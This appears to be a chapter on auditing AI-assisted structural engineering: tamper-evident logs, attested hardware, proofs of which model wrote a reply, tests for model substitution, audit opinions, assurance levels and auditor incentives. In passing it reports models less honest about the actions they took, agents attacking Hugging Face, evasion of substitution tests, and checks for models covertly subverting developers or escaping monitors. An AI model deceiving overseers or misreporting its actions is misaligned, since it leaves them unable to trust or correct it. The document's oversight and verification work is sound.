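Even if the supplier promises to keep one named version of its model available throughout the audit, the consultancy has only the supplier's word that this version is the one answering. Auditors of AI-assisted work often encounter three such claims: that a particular model version produced a particular output, that somebody ran a test as reported, and that nobody has altered a record since it was made. Cryptography and secure hardware can provide evidence for all three without showing the auditor the model. Protecting a record takes very little computing, but proving which model wrote a reply takes roughly 70 to 95 times the computing needed to produce it.

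### Records that nobody has altered

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under a modern function. If the consultancy sends its client the hash of a calculation today, the client can't read the calculation from it, but can use it in two years to check that the file it receives is the same one.

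Sending a hash in advance also commits the sender to a choice before anyone knows the result. For example, an auditor who plants 50 errors can give the consultancy the hash of the list before the test and the list itself afterwards. The consultancy can then confirm that the auditor didn't remove errors that its engineers caught. If the committed file is easy to guess, such as "pass" or "fail", the sender must add a random string before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches.

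A hash doesn't show who made the file or when, and its owner may have prepared a second version. A digital signature shows who vouches for the file. To settle the date, and to make a second version hard to pass off, the consultancy can keep a log that an outsider witnesses:

1. At the end of each day, software hashes that day's 16 calculation files.
2. The software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives eight hashes, then four, two and one. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
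3. The consultancy signs the root and sends it to the outsider, called a witness, who stores it with the date.
4. Two years later, an auditor hashes one calculation, combines the result with four other hashes that the consultancy supplies, and checks that the outcome equals the root the witness holds.

To check one calculation out of 16, the auditor needs four extra hashes, which take up 128 bytes if each is 32 bytes long, and doesn't have to see the other 15 calculations. If the log is one growing tree, a similar check on an old root and a new one shows that the old entries are still there and unchanged. Ghanem and Al-Bander take this design from certificate transparency, the public logs of website certificates. Storing one root for each working day of a year would take about 8 kilobytes. The size of the model hardly matters either, because the weights of even a very large model can be hashed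 like any other file.

### Tests that somebody ran as reported

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that outsiders have to take a developer's benchmark results at face value. If the developer publishes hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring rule before the test, it can't change any of them afterwards, but the developer could still invent the score.

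Secure hardware can close that gap. A secure processor keeps a program and its data in protected memory that the machine's owner can't read or change, and it signs a statement of which program it ran. This signed statement is an attestation. An audit could use it as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program that loads a model, puts the auditor's questions to it and releases only the score. Both read the code and compute its hash.
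2. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the questions, both in encrypted form. Only the secure processor can decrypt them.
3. The processor runs the program and signs a report containing the score and the hashes of the program, weights and questions.
4. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the hashes are the agreed ones.

The auditor never sees the weights. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its next model on them.

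Ghanem and Al-Bander report that researchers have already run benchmark audits in secure hardware. The processor does the model's ordinary arithmetic, and most of the extra work is encrypting data on its way in and out, so a test takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of the same answers would. The secure processors' memory limits the size of the model.

The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has broken the chip. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention the hardware's history of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing. This weakness matters here because the machine will often be in the developer's own building, so a neutral data centre would be a better place for it. The attestation also covers only which program ran, so it would still be genuine if a bug in the agreed program produced a wrong score.

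The report ties the score to one set of weights, but customers may be using another. To show that they are the same, the servers that answer customers would have to attest the same hash of the weights. South and colleagues propose replacing the hardware with cryptographic proofs, which anyone could check, that a committed model gave particular answers to a test set. Whether that is practical depends on how much computation each proof takes.

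### Replies that a stated model produced

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. It then answers the prompt with a version of the model that computes only in whole numbers. A program called the prover expresses every multiplication, rounding and table lookup in that run as equations and builds a proof that they all hold. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

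The check is much quicker than repeating the calculation because it tests random combinations of the equations, and one false step would make nearly all of them fail. Solberg (2026) puts the chance that a false proof survives at about 2⁻¹⁰³, or one in 10³¹, under standard cryptographic assumptions (*Sable*).

The calculation must use whole numbers because a proof needs exactly one right answer. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results can change with the software or with how many requests a processor handles at once.

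The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Sable is a separate system for smaller models.

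| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model shown | 13 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 16 billion of them used for each token | 32 billion |
| Text covered | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens, or 16,384 at most |
| Time per proof on one processor | 803 s | about 9 s, in batches of 24 | 92.5 s, or 398 s for the longest text |
| Size of a proof | 183 kB, for a 7-billion model | 19 MB | about 140 MB |
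| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The following figures are mostly the developers' own measurements, taken on different processors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times the resources of ordinary processing, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but his baseline is his own serving software, which is slower than the usual kind. Compared with a standard program, Sable uses about 90 times the resources, so the two systems are about equal relative to normal use. At public rental prices, a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

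A start-up called Attestable has announced similar speeds. The company calls its benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, and Infobae reports that it hasn't published its code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements.

The limits of the two 2026 systems matter more to an auditor than their speed. Both prove something about a whole-number version of the model, which isn't quite the model people normally use. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies written in the ordinary way with FlashProve's version, and none matched that version's top choice at every position. A provider therefore generally can't prove afterwards exactly what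 its ordinary model wrote. To be able to prove its replies, it has to serve the whole-number version from the start.

By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the single token that follows a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Solberg points out that a reply the provider cut short would still pass. His system competes with FlashProve, but the point follows from what the proof covers. Sable proves every token and the rule for stopping, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all. Solberg therefore recommends it only for open-weight models.

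Checking FlashProve's proofs takes 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. The provider's preparation takes 39 minutes per model and then covers about 16 million requests. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but that proof doesn't extend to the fast checking program that customers would normally run. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

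Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers of a run and reveals only a few of them, chosen at random. The paper reports that committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one. A single dishonest reply may well go undetected, so the method suits a provider that answers many requests and would face serious consequences if caught. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights.

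Another approach attaches compressed activations to each reply so that a verifier can compare them with those from a genuine run. MATS, a research training programme, lists one such method that used two tokens to detect, almost perfectly, a copy of a model with its weights reduced to four bits each. A verifier who holds the original weights can make this comparison, so the approach could suit a laboratory that both sides trust with a copy of them.

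### Statistical tests of commercial interfaces

Most suppliers offer no proofs, so outsiders have examined replies for signs that a provider might be using a cheaper model than the one it advertises to save money. In one audit, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta published. Eleven gave measurably different distributions of answers. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because a compressed copy of the right model or a different setting can also cause one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites later measurements of resold interfaces that found silent downgrades, switched models and incorrect bills.

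Such an audit sends the same prompts, many times over, to the interface and to a trusted copy of the claimed model. It then measures how far apart the two sets of replies are, and compares that distance with what chance alone would produce. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the method to a model's choices between tools. In the simplest form of such a measure, if the claimed model picks tool i with frequency pᵢ and the interface picks it with frequency qᵢ, the distance is

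D = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Suppose the genuine model searches the design code 70% of the time and opens a calculator 30% of the time, while a cheaper model does each half the time. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, D is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. If it uses the cheaper model for only one request in ten, the observed frequencies are 68% and 32%, and D falls to 0.0008. With 200 replies, chance typically moves the observed search frequency by about three percentage points, so the auditor wouldn't notice a two-point shift.

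*AgentProv* reports that its test rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models it tried. An auditor would also need to know how often the test wrongly flags an honest provider. *AgentProv* warns that tests of ordinary text can make this mistake.

False accusations of model substitution are likely because providers have legitimate reasons to change their settings. They may add standing instructions, discourage repetition or adjust the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on such settings shifting a whole batch of replies together, whereas a substitute model writes individual replies that remain unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. The paper measured validity on 26 honest commercial interfaces serving two open-weight models and added six substitute models, for 143,955 replies in total. It reports that competing tests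 that make the same allowances have no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

Some of these tests can also be fooled. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass as a stronger one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods that look only at a model's outputs or style often hold up poorly against realistic substitution.

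Every such test needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and only the developer has one if the model is closed. The consultancy could therefore test a reseller against the developer's interface, but it has no independent reference for testing the developer. Its 50 unpublished test joints would show that something had changed, but not what.

A developer could also answer auditors differently from users. To detect this, the auditor can send the same questions through both the audit connection and ordinary customer accounts, at times the developer can't predict, and apply the same statistical comparison. Goyal and colleagues simulated probes that looked for manipulated answers using only the audit connection, and these did only moderately well. Proofs or attestations would be stronger evidence, because the auditor could check that the audited model and the public one have the same fingerprint.

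### Who could have altered the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence on a scale from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it without detection. They developed the scale for AI agents, but it also fits an engineering firm's records.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | The system, its operator or its provider |
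| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries in a log whose roots an outsider holds | The provider, by inventing an entry before logging it |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware or a proof of the model's run | Somebody who breaks the secure hardware or its chain of trust |

An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If an auditor checks a proof of the model's reply but takes the engineer's review from an ordinary office database, the evidence for a conclusion that needs both is grade 1.

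Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled a regulator-appointed auditor who used different AI systems from the audited organisation but had only the provider's logs. The auditor caught 85.9% of one kind of fault and all of another, but none of the cases in which an operator had rewritten the log or the two sides' AI systems had colluded. The percentages depend on values the researchers assumed. The zeros follow from their assumption that rewriting and collusion can't be detected from a log that somebody could have altered.

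A witnessed log prevents changes to an entry after it is recorded, but it doesn't ensure that the entry is true. Only grade 3 addresses this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that their two highest levels of audit assurance were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The higher of the two would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

Even grade 3 evidence may cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses in 4,734 observations. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's software. The company could correctly hash such a reading, sign the hash and have it witnessed, but the hash would cover only the first eight megabytes of the page.

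One proposed remedy is for every record that a conclusion depends on to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the recorder left out and why. Without this information, the auditor can justify conclusions only about the part observed. The consultancy's records would have this problem if its software logged only the status and the final bolt force and left out any warning in the reply.

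### What the consultancy should keep with each calculation

An auditor who comes back in two years may find that the supplier has withdrawn the model and that the engineer has left. For each joint, the consultancy should therefore keep:

- the drawings and loads, with revision numbers, as they stood when the assistant started;
- everything sent to the model, including the standing instructions, the template and any settings;
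- the model version named in the reply, the supplier's reference for the request, and the time;
- the whole reply before anyone edited it, with a note of whether it finished or hit a length limit;
- the inputs, outputs and version of any program that recalculated the joint;
- the reviewer's name, comments and changes, and the calculation as signed;
- a serial number, so that a missing calculation leaves a gap.

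The software should log the hash of the reply as soon as it arrives, before an engineer opens it, and add the signed calculation later as a separate entry. It can then send the daily root hash to a witness, such as a commercial timestamping service, rather than to the consultancy's own IT provider. The consultancy must keep the files as well as the hashes, since nobody can recover a lost drawing from its hash.

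Two years later, the auditor picks a joint in the finished building and finds its serial number. The auditor checks the files against the witness's root, then reads the drawing revision and the original draft. If the drawing shows a 10 mm gap and the draft uses 50 mm, the assistant had the information but did not use it. If the log contains an earlier revision without the gap, the error came from somewhere other than the assistant. The auditor starts from the building because serial numbers reveal calculations that disappeared from the log, but not those that never entered it.

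These records are grade 2. They show that nobody changed the draft after the software logged it, but they can't show that the named model wrote it. The consultancy could ask the supplier to sign each reply together with the version name. The supplier couldn't later deny having made the statement, but the signature wouldn't prove that the statement was true.

If the consultancy switched to an open-weight model so that the auditor could rerun drafts, it should also log the hash of the weights and keep the exact software, though a rerun might still differ slightly. The consultancy could also use a system like Sable to produce proofs. If every request fitted into 4,096 tokens, proofs for 4,000 calculations would cost about $256 a year in processor time and take up more than half a terabyte of storage. However, the consultancy would have to use the whole-number version of a fairly small model,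 which might make more errors than the present assistant. For most joints, the money would be better spent on recalculation.

### What no proof of origin can show

These techniques all concern where an output or record came from. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that good evidence from a badly designed audit is only "well-attested irrelevance". Even a proven benchmark score may come from irrelevant problems or a faulty answer key.

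The techniques also do not show that the model is good enough for the task. If the supplier gave a perfect zero-knowledge proof that the advertised model wrote the fin-plate draft, the auditor would know which model had used 50 mm for the distance e, but would still have to recalculate the joint from the drawing to find out that it fails.

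## Writing the audit opinion and deciding when it expires

By this stage the consultancy's auditor has recalculated 400 joints, tested the engineers who sign them and found that the supplier will confirm little about its model. A contractor deciding whether to build a joint can't read all that evidence. The auditor therefore writes an opinion, a short formal statement of how far the evidence supports the claim, and states the conditions under which it holds.

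### Four forms of opinion

Financial auditors use four forms of opinion, which also suit technical work. An auditor gives a clean opinion when there is enough evidence and it supports the claim. If the evidence supports all but part of the claim, the auditor gives a qualified opinion and names that part. An auditor who concludes that the claim is wrong gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to judge gives no opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer.

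Under ISA 705, the international standard for audit opinions that aren't clean, the auditor chooses an opinion by judging whether a problem is material and whether it is pervasive. Roughly, a problem is material if it could change a decision that somebody bases on the accounts, and pervasive if the auditor can't confine it to one part of them. A material error leads to a qualified opinion if the auditor can confine it, and to an adverse opinion if it is pervasive. If evidence is missing, the auditor gives a qualified opinion when the possible effect is confined, and otherwise gives no opinion.

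The form of the opinion also depends heavily on how the claim is worded. The auditor estimated that 1.9% of the consultancy's signed calculations have unsafe errors, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 4.3%. Suppose the consultancy also designs a few footbridges, and none of their joints were in the sample. The same evidence would then justify any of the four forms, depending on the wording.

| Claim | What the evidence shows | Opinion |
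|---|---|---|
| Every signed calculation complies with the code | Six of the 400 don't | Adverse |
| Fewer than 1% have unsafe errors | The rate is probably higher, but could be 0.8% | None |
| Fewer than 5% have unsafe errors, footbridges included | The whole interval is below 5%, but for buildings only | Qualified: except footbridges |
| Fewer than 5% of building joints have unsafe errors | The whole interval is below 5% | Clean |

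The clean opinion in the last row is accurate but nearly useless, because the claim would allow up to 200 unsafe joints a year. A firm that saw the results first could word its claim to earn a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors register the questions, the measures and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results.

An auditor who checks only a sample cannot give a clean opinion on a claim that contains the word "every". If all six errors had come from one template, the auditor could have confined the problem to that template, but could still have said only that errors elsewhere were rare.

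Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 as precedent. This seems to go further than the standard, under which the auditor would qualify the opinion or give none, without presuming that the withheld evidence is unfavorable. It would also be unfair to the consultancy, since the supplier is the one keeping the model closed.

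### What the auditor has to disclose

Brundage and colleagues list what an audit report should contain:

- the scope, with every exclusion and the reason for it, such as lack of time or a refusal of access;
- the level of assurance;
- the conclusions, with any reservations;
- the reasoning behind each conclusion, in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps;
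- recommendations for fixing what the auditor found.

A reader also needs to know how the auditor drew the sample and what financial or personal ties the auditor has to the company. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, but would record its objections and the auditor's replies so that a reader can see whether pressure changed the report. The board would get the full report, and the public could get a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

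Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how disclosure can work when much of the evidence is confidential. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

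The terms are stricter about what employees say. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know roughly where information is missing, but not what it is.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other fields distinguish limited assurance, where they say only that they found nothing wrong, from reasonable assurance, where they state that the claim holds. For companies that develop the most capable AI models, Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels involve more time and information and rely less on the company's honesty.

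| Level | Duration | Information | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and output probabilities; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Partial access to internals; safety documents, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, staff interviews | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
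| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; the right to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, attested hardware, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

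An AAL-1 auditor can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not a gap between the company's documents and its practice. An AAL-2 auditor can find that gap in the areas examined, and can catch a company that reported only its favourable test results. Auditors below AAL-3 would probably miss undisclosed training runs.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, for example companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant early investment.

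Practice was well short of this. A December 2025 survey of the field found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and that companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they used. Most assessments examined a model at a single point in time and covered little of how the company makes decisions. The survey included METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

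Apollo's four months inside OpenAI, with unreleased models and training data, look closer to AAL-2 in time and access. But they cover only the risk that models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

### Cost and false comfort

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but most engineering firms could not afford even the lowest. However, those estimates are for examining the developers of frontier models. The consultancy's auditor checked 400 signed calculations and 50 with planted errors, which at 45 minutes each is about 340 hours, or nine weeks' work for one engineer. Recalculating all 4,000 by hand would take 3,000 hours.

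False comfort is harder to deal with, because many readers will see the word "audited" and read no further. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. Accountants call a limited-assurance engagement a review, which would be a better name for an AAL-1 engagement too.

The levels could also mislead because they grade the auditor's work. An AAL-3 audit could conclude, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor, but "AAL-3" would still sound like a good mark in a press release. A single number also fits some engagements badly. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack lasted six days, which is short even for AAL-1, yet the investigators read the agents' raw reasoning and could say a good deal about one week's events.

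A weak audit opinion is still better than the company's own word, which is often the alternative. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible remedy for this weakness. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 gives the length of the evaluation and the type of access in the same sentence as the finding, so anyone who quotes the sentence must also quote its limits or visibly cut them.

### Connecting the evidence to the conclusion

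An audit's conclusion may not follow from its evidence, even if all the evidence is sound. A safety case guards against this by setting out each step of the argument, so that critics can challenge the steps one at a time. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

Suppose the consultancy responds to the audit by installing a separate program that recalculates its fin plates. It argues that a contractor may safely build any fin-plate joint it issues, for four reasons:

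1. The program applies Eurocode 3 correctly. It matched 40 joints that an engineer had worked by hand.
2. It takes dimensions and loads from the drawings, never from the assistant's draft. The auditor traced the inputs of 60 runs.
3. It runs on every joint. The log has a run for every serial number.
4. No failing joint goes out. The auditor tried to release ten failing joints, and the software refused each time.

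Suppose the program checks the five-bolt version of the fin plate from a drawing with a 10 mm gap, finds 73.8 kN on the outer bolts and passes the joint. A week later the designer replaces the column with one 80 mm narrower on the same centre line and leaves the beam alone. The column face moves back 40 mm, so the gap grows to 50 mm. The force rises to 97.7 kN, which is more than the bolt's resistance of 94.1 kN, and the contractor builds from the new drawing.

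All four reasons are still true, but the case lacks a fifth, that the contractor builds from the same drawing revision that the program read. The consultancy could supply this reason by having the software compare revision numbers whenever it issues a drawing. An auditor who only checked each piece of evidence would have missed the gap, so it helps to ask whether every reason could be true and the conclusion still false.

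The same question is useful for the four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitors couldn't recognise subversion, its records would show no attempts even if models had made some.

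*Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that developers of frontier AI systems should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI moved towards this after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

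Under the guidelines, developers would review training data by machine and by hand, set thresholds for how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. A monitor would pause a run automatically if it detected dangerous actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines don't cover deployment.

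Others would write down their objections in advance, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That criticism is fair because a list of good practices, like the consultancy's four reasons on their own, lacks the question that exposes the gap.

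By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, so outsiders still have to trust that the arguments are sound.

### When an opinion expires

An audit opinion about future work is valid only while the audited conditions hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list those conditions, such as the model version and its settings, and define which changes are material. A material change would automatically suspend or downgrade the opinion pending review. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to have its certificate amended.

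A newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people want) and was less honest about which actions it had taken. A favourable audit opinion on GPT-6 Astra would have been misleading if applied to its successor.

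If every edit voided the opinion, the consultancy would either stop improving its prompts or stop reporting its edits. There is no agreed threshold for how large a change in capability should trigger a new audit. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for industry-wide limits might help set one. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the shared benchmarks would draw partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity would be a poor measure of how well a model handles steel connections, so the consultancy needs its own list of changes that require a new audit.

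| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a sudden rise in wrong answers on the 50 weekly test joints | The 1.9% no longer describes new work; the auditor draws a fresh sample |
| New template, standing instruction or connected tool | The consultancy retests the joints that it affects |
| New kind of structure, such as a footbridge | The opinion doesn't cover it until an auditor has tested it |
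| New version of the recalculation program, or a new source for its inputs | Nobody issues joints until the program passes its hand-worked cases again |
| An unsafe signed joint comes to light | The auditor finds out how it got through and decides whether the opinion stands |
| Corrected spelling in a template | The consultancy logs the edit |

Brundage and colleagues also propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Governance and safety culture would get a deep review once or twice a year, each release or incident would prompt its own review, and software would continuously monitor the fast-changing parts.

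The recalculation program would give the consultancy continuous monitoring at almost no extra cost, since it compares every draft with an independent result. In the auditor's sample, 20 of the 400 drafts (5%) were unsafe before an engineer saw them, so the program should catch about four in a week of 80 drafts. If the consultancy investigates any week with ten or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in three years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the chance of an alarm would be 28% in any one week and 73% within four weeks. A slower rise could go unnoticed for much longer, so the opinion should also have a fixed end date.

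### The consultancy's opinion

The auditor's draft might read as follows.

> The auditor gives an adverse opinion on the claim that every connection calculation the consultancy issues complies with Eurocode 3. The auditor drew a random sample of 400 from the 4,000 calculations that engineers signed in the year to 30 September 2026, and six of them pass joints that fail the code. An engineer recalculated each joint from the drawings and loads, and a second engineer confirmed every error. The first engineer had caught 40 of 50 planted errors. Allowing for errors that the first engineer would miss, the auditor estimates that 1.9% of the year's calculations, or about 75, are unsafe, with a 95% interval from 32 to 172. The interval assumes that errors don't cluster, and the six errors came from six different templates. The audit excluded footbridges, foundations and work on site. The auditor gives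 no opinion on the AI model because the supplier allowed only ordinary customer access, so the auditor can't confirm which version wrote each draft or predict how the model would handle unfamiliar joints. The consultancy chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee, and the auditor sells it no other services. The assistant may suggest code clauses to an engineer who works from an independent list of checks. It may draft connections for buildings once an auditor has approved a separate program that recalculates every joint from the drawing revision the contractor will use. An engineer must also confirm the load cases and the assumed stiffness, and nobody should build from a draft that an engineer has only read. These permissions end on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the assistant, the program or the type of work changes in a way listed in the schedule of changes.

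The adverse opinion doesn't expire, because it covers calculations that engineers have already signed, and a better model next year won't correct them. The auditor has identified six unsafe calculations, which leaves about 69 that nobody has found. Contractors may already have built some of those joints. The first recommendation should therefore be to redo the 3,600 calculations outside the sample, starting with the joints that hold up columns and long-span beams, and to warn the owners of any building where a calculation fails.

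## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditors

The consultancy's audit opinion discloses that the firm chose and paid its own auditor. Financial auditors and most outside auditors of AI systems work under the same arrangement. It gives an auditor a reason to be lenient, because a dissatisfied client can hire somebody else next year. The best evidence on how much this matters, and on what happens when somebody other than the client chooses and pays the auditor, comes from factories in India.

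### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running.

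Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half the factories under a new system in 2009 and 2010:

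- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

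To test how honest auditors were under the old system, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. For particulates (fine dust and soot), the auditors reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, where a report is least likely to attract attention.

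| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in 2010, and they reported higher pollution at factories that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the change in incentives mattered more than any differences between auditors.

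Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories.

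The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a side payment if nobody repeated the readings. Back-checks would achieve little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would win business. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

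### Whether the result transfers to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But the consultancy resembles a Gujarat factory in several relevant ways. Recalculating a joint is at least as repeatable as a pollution reading, and many engineers can do it. An insurer or a professional body could collect a fee from every consultancy, choose auditors at random and pay them a set rate.

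A second engineer could then recalculate 80 of the 400 joints in the auditor's sample. If the sample contained 12 unsafe joints and the auditor reported only six, the second engineer would have a 74% chance of finding at least one of the other six, assuming they missed nothing in the joints they checked. An audit of this size takes about 340 hours, so a contractor should distrust one whose fee would cover only 50.

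Random assignment and back-checks would be harder to apply to the companies that develop the most capable models, of which there are about five. Few organisations can examine their models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A random draw among a handful of specialists could assign an expert on biological weapons to investigate whether a model deceives its developer. A back-check would also require a second evaluator with the same access to the same version of the model, and that version may no longer be running.

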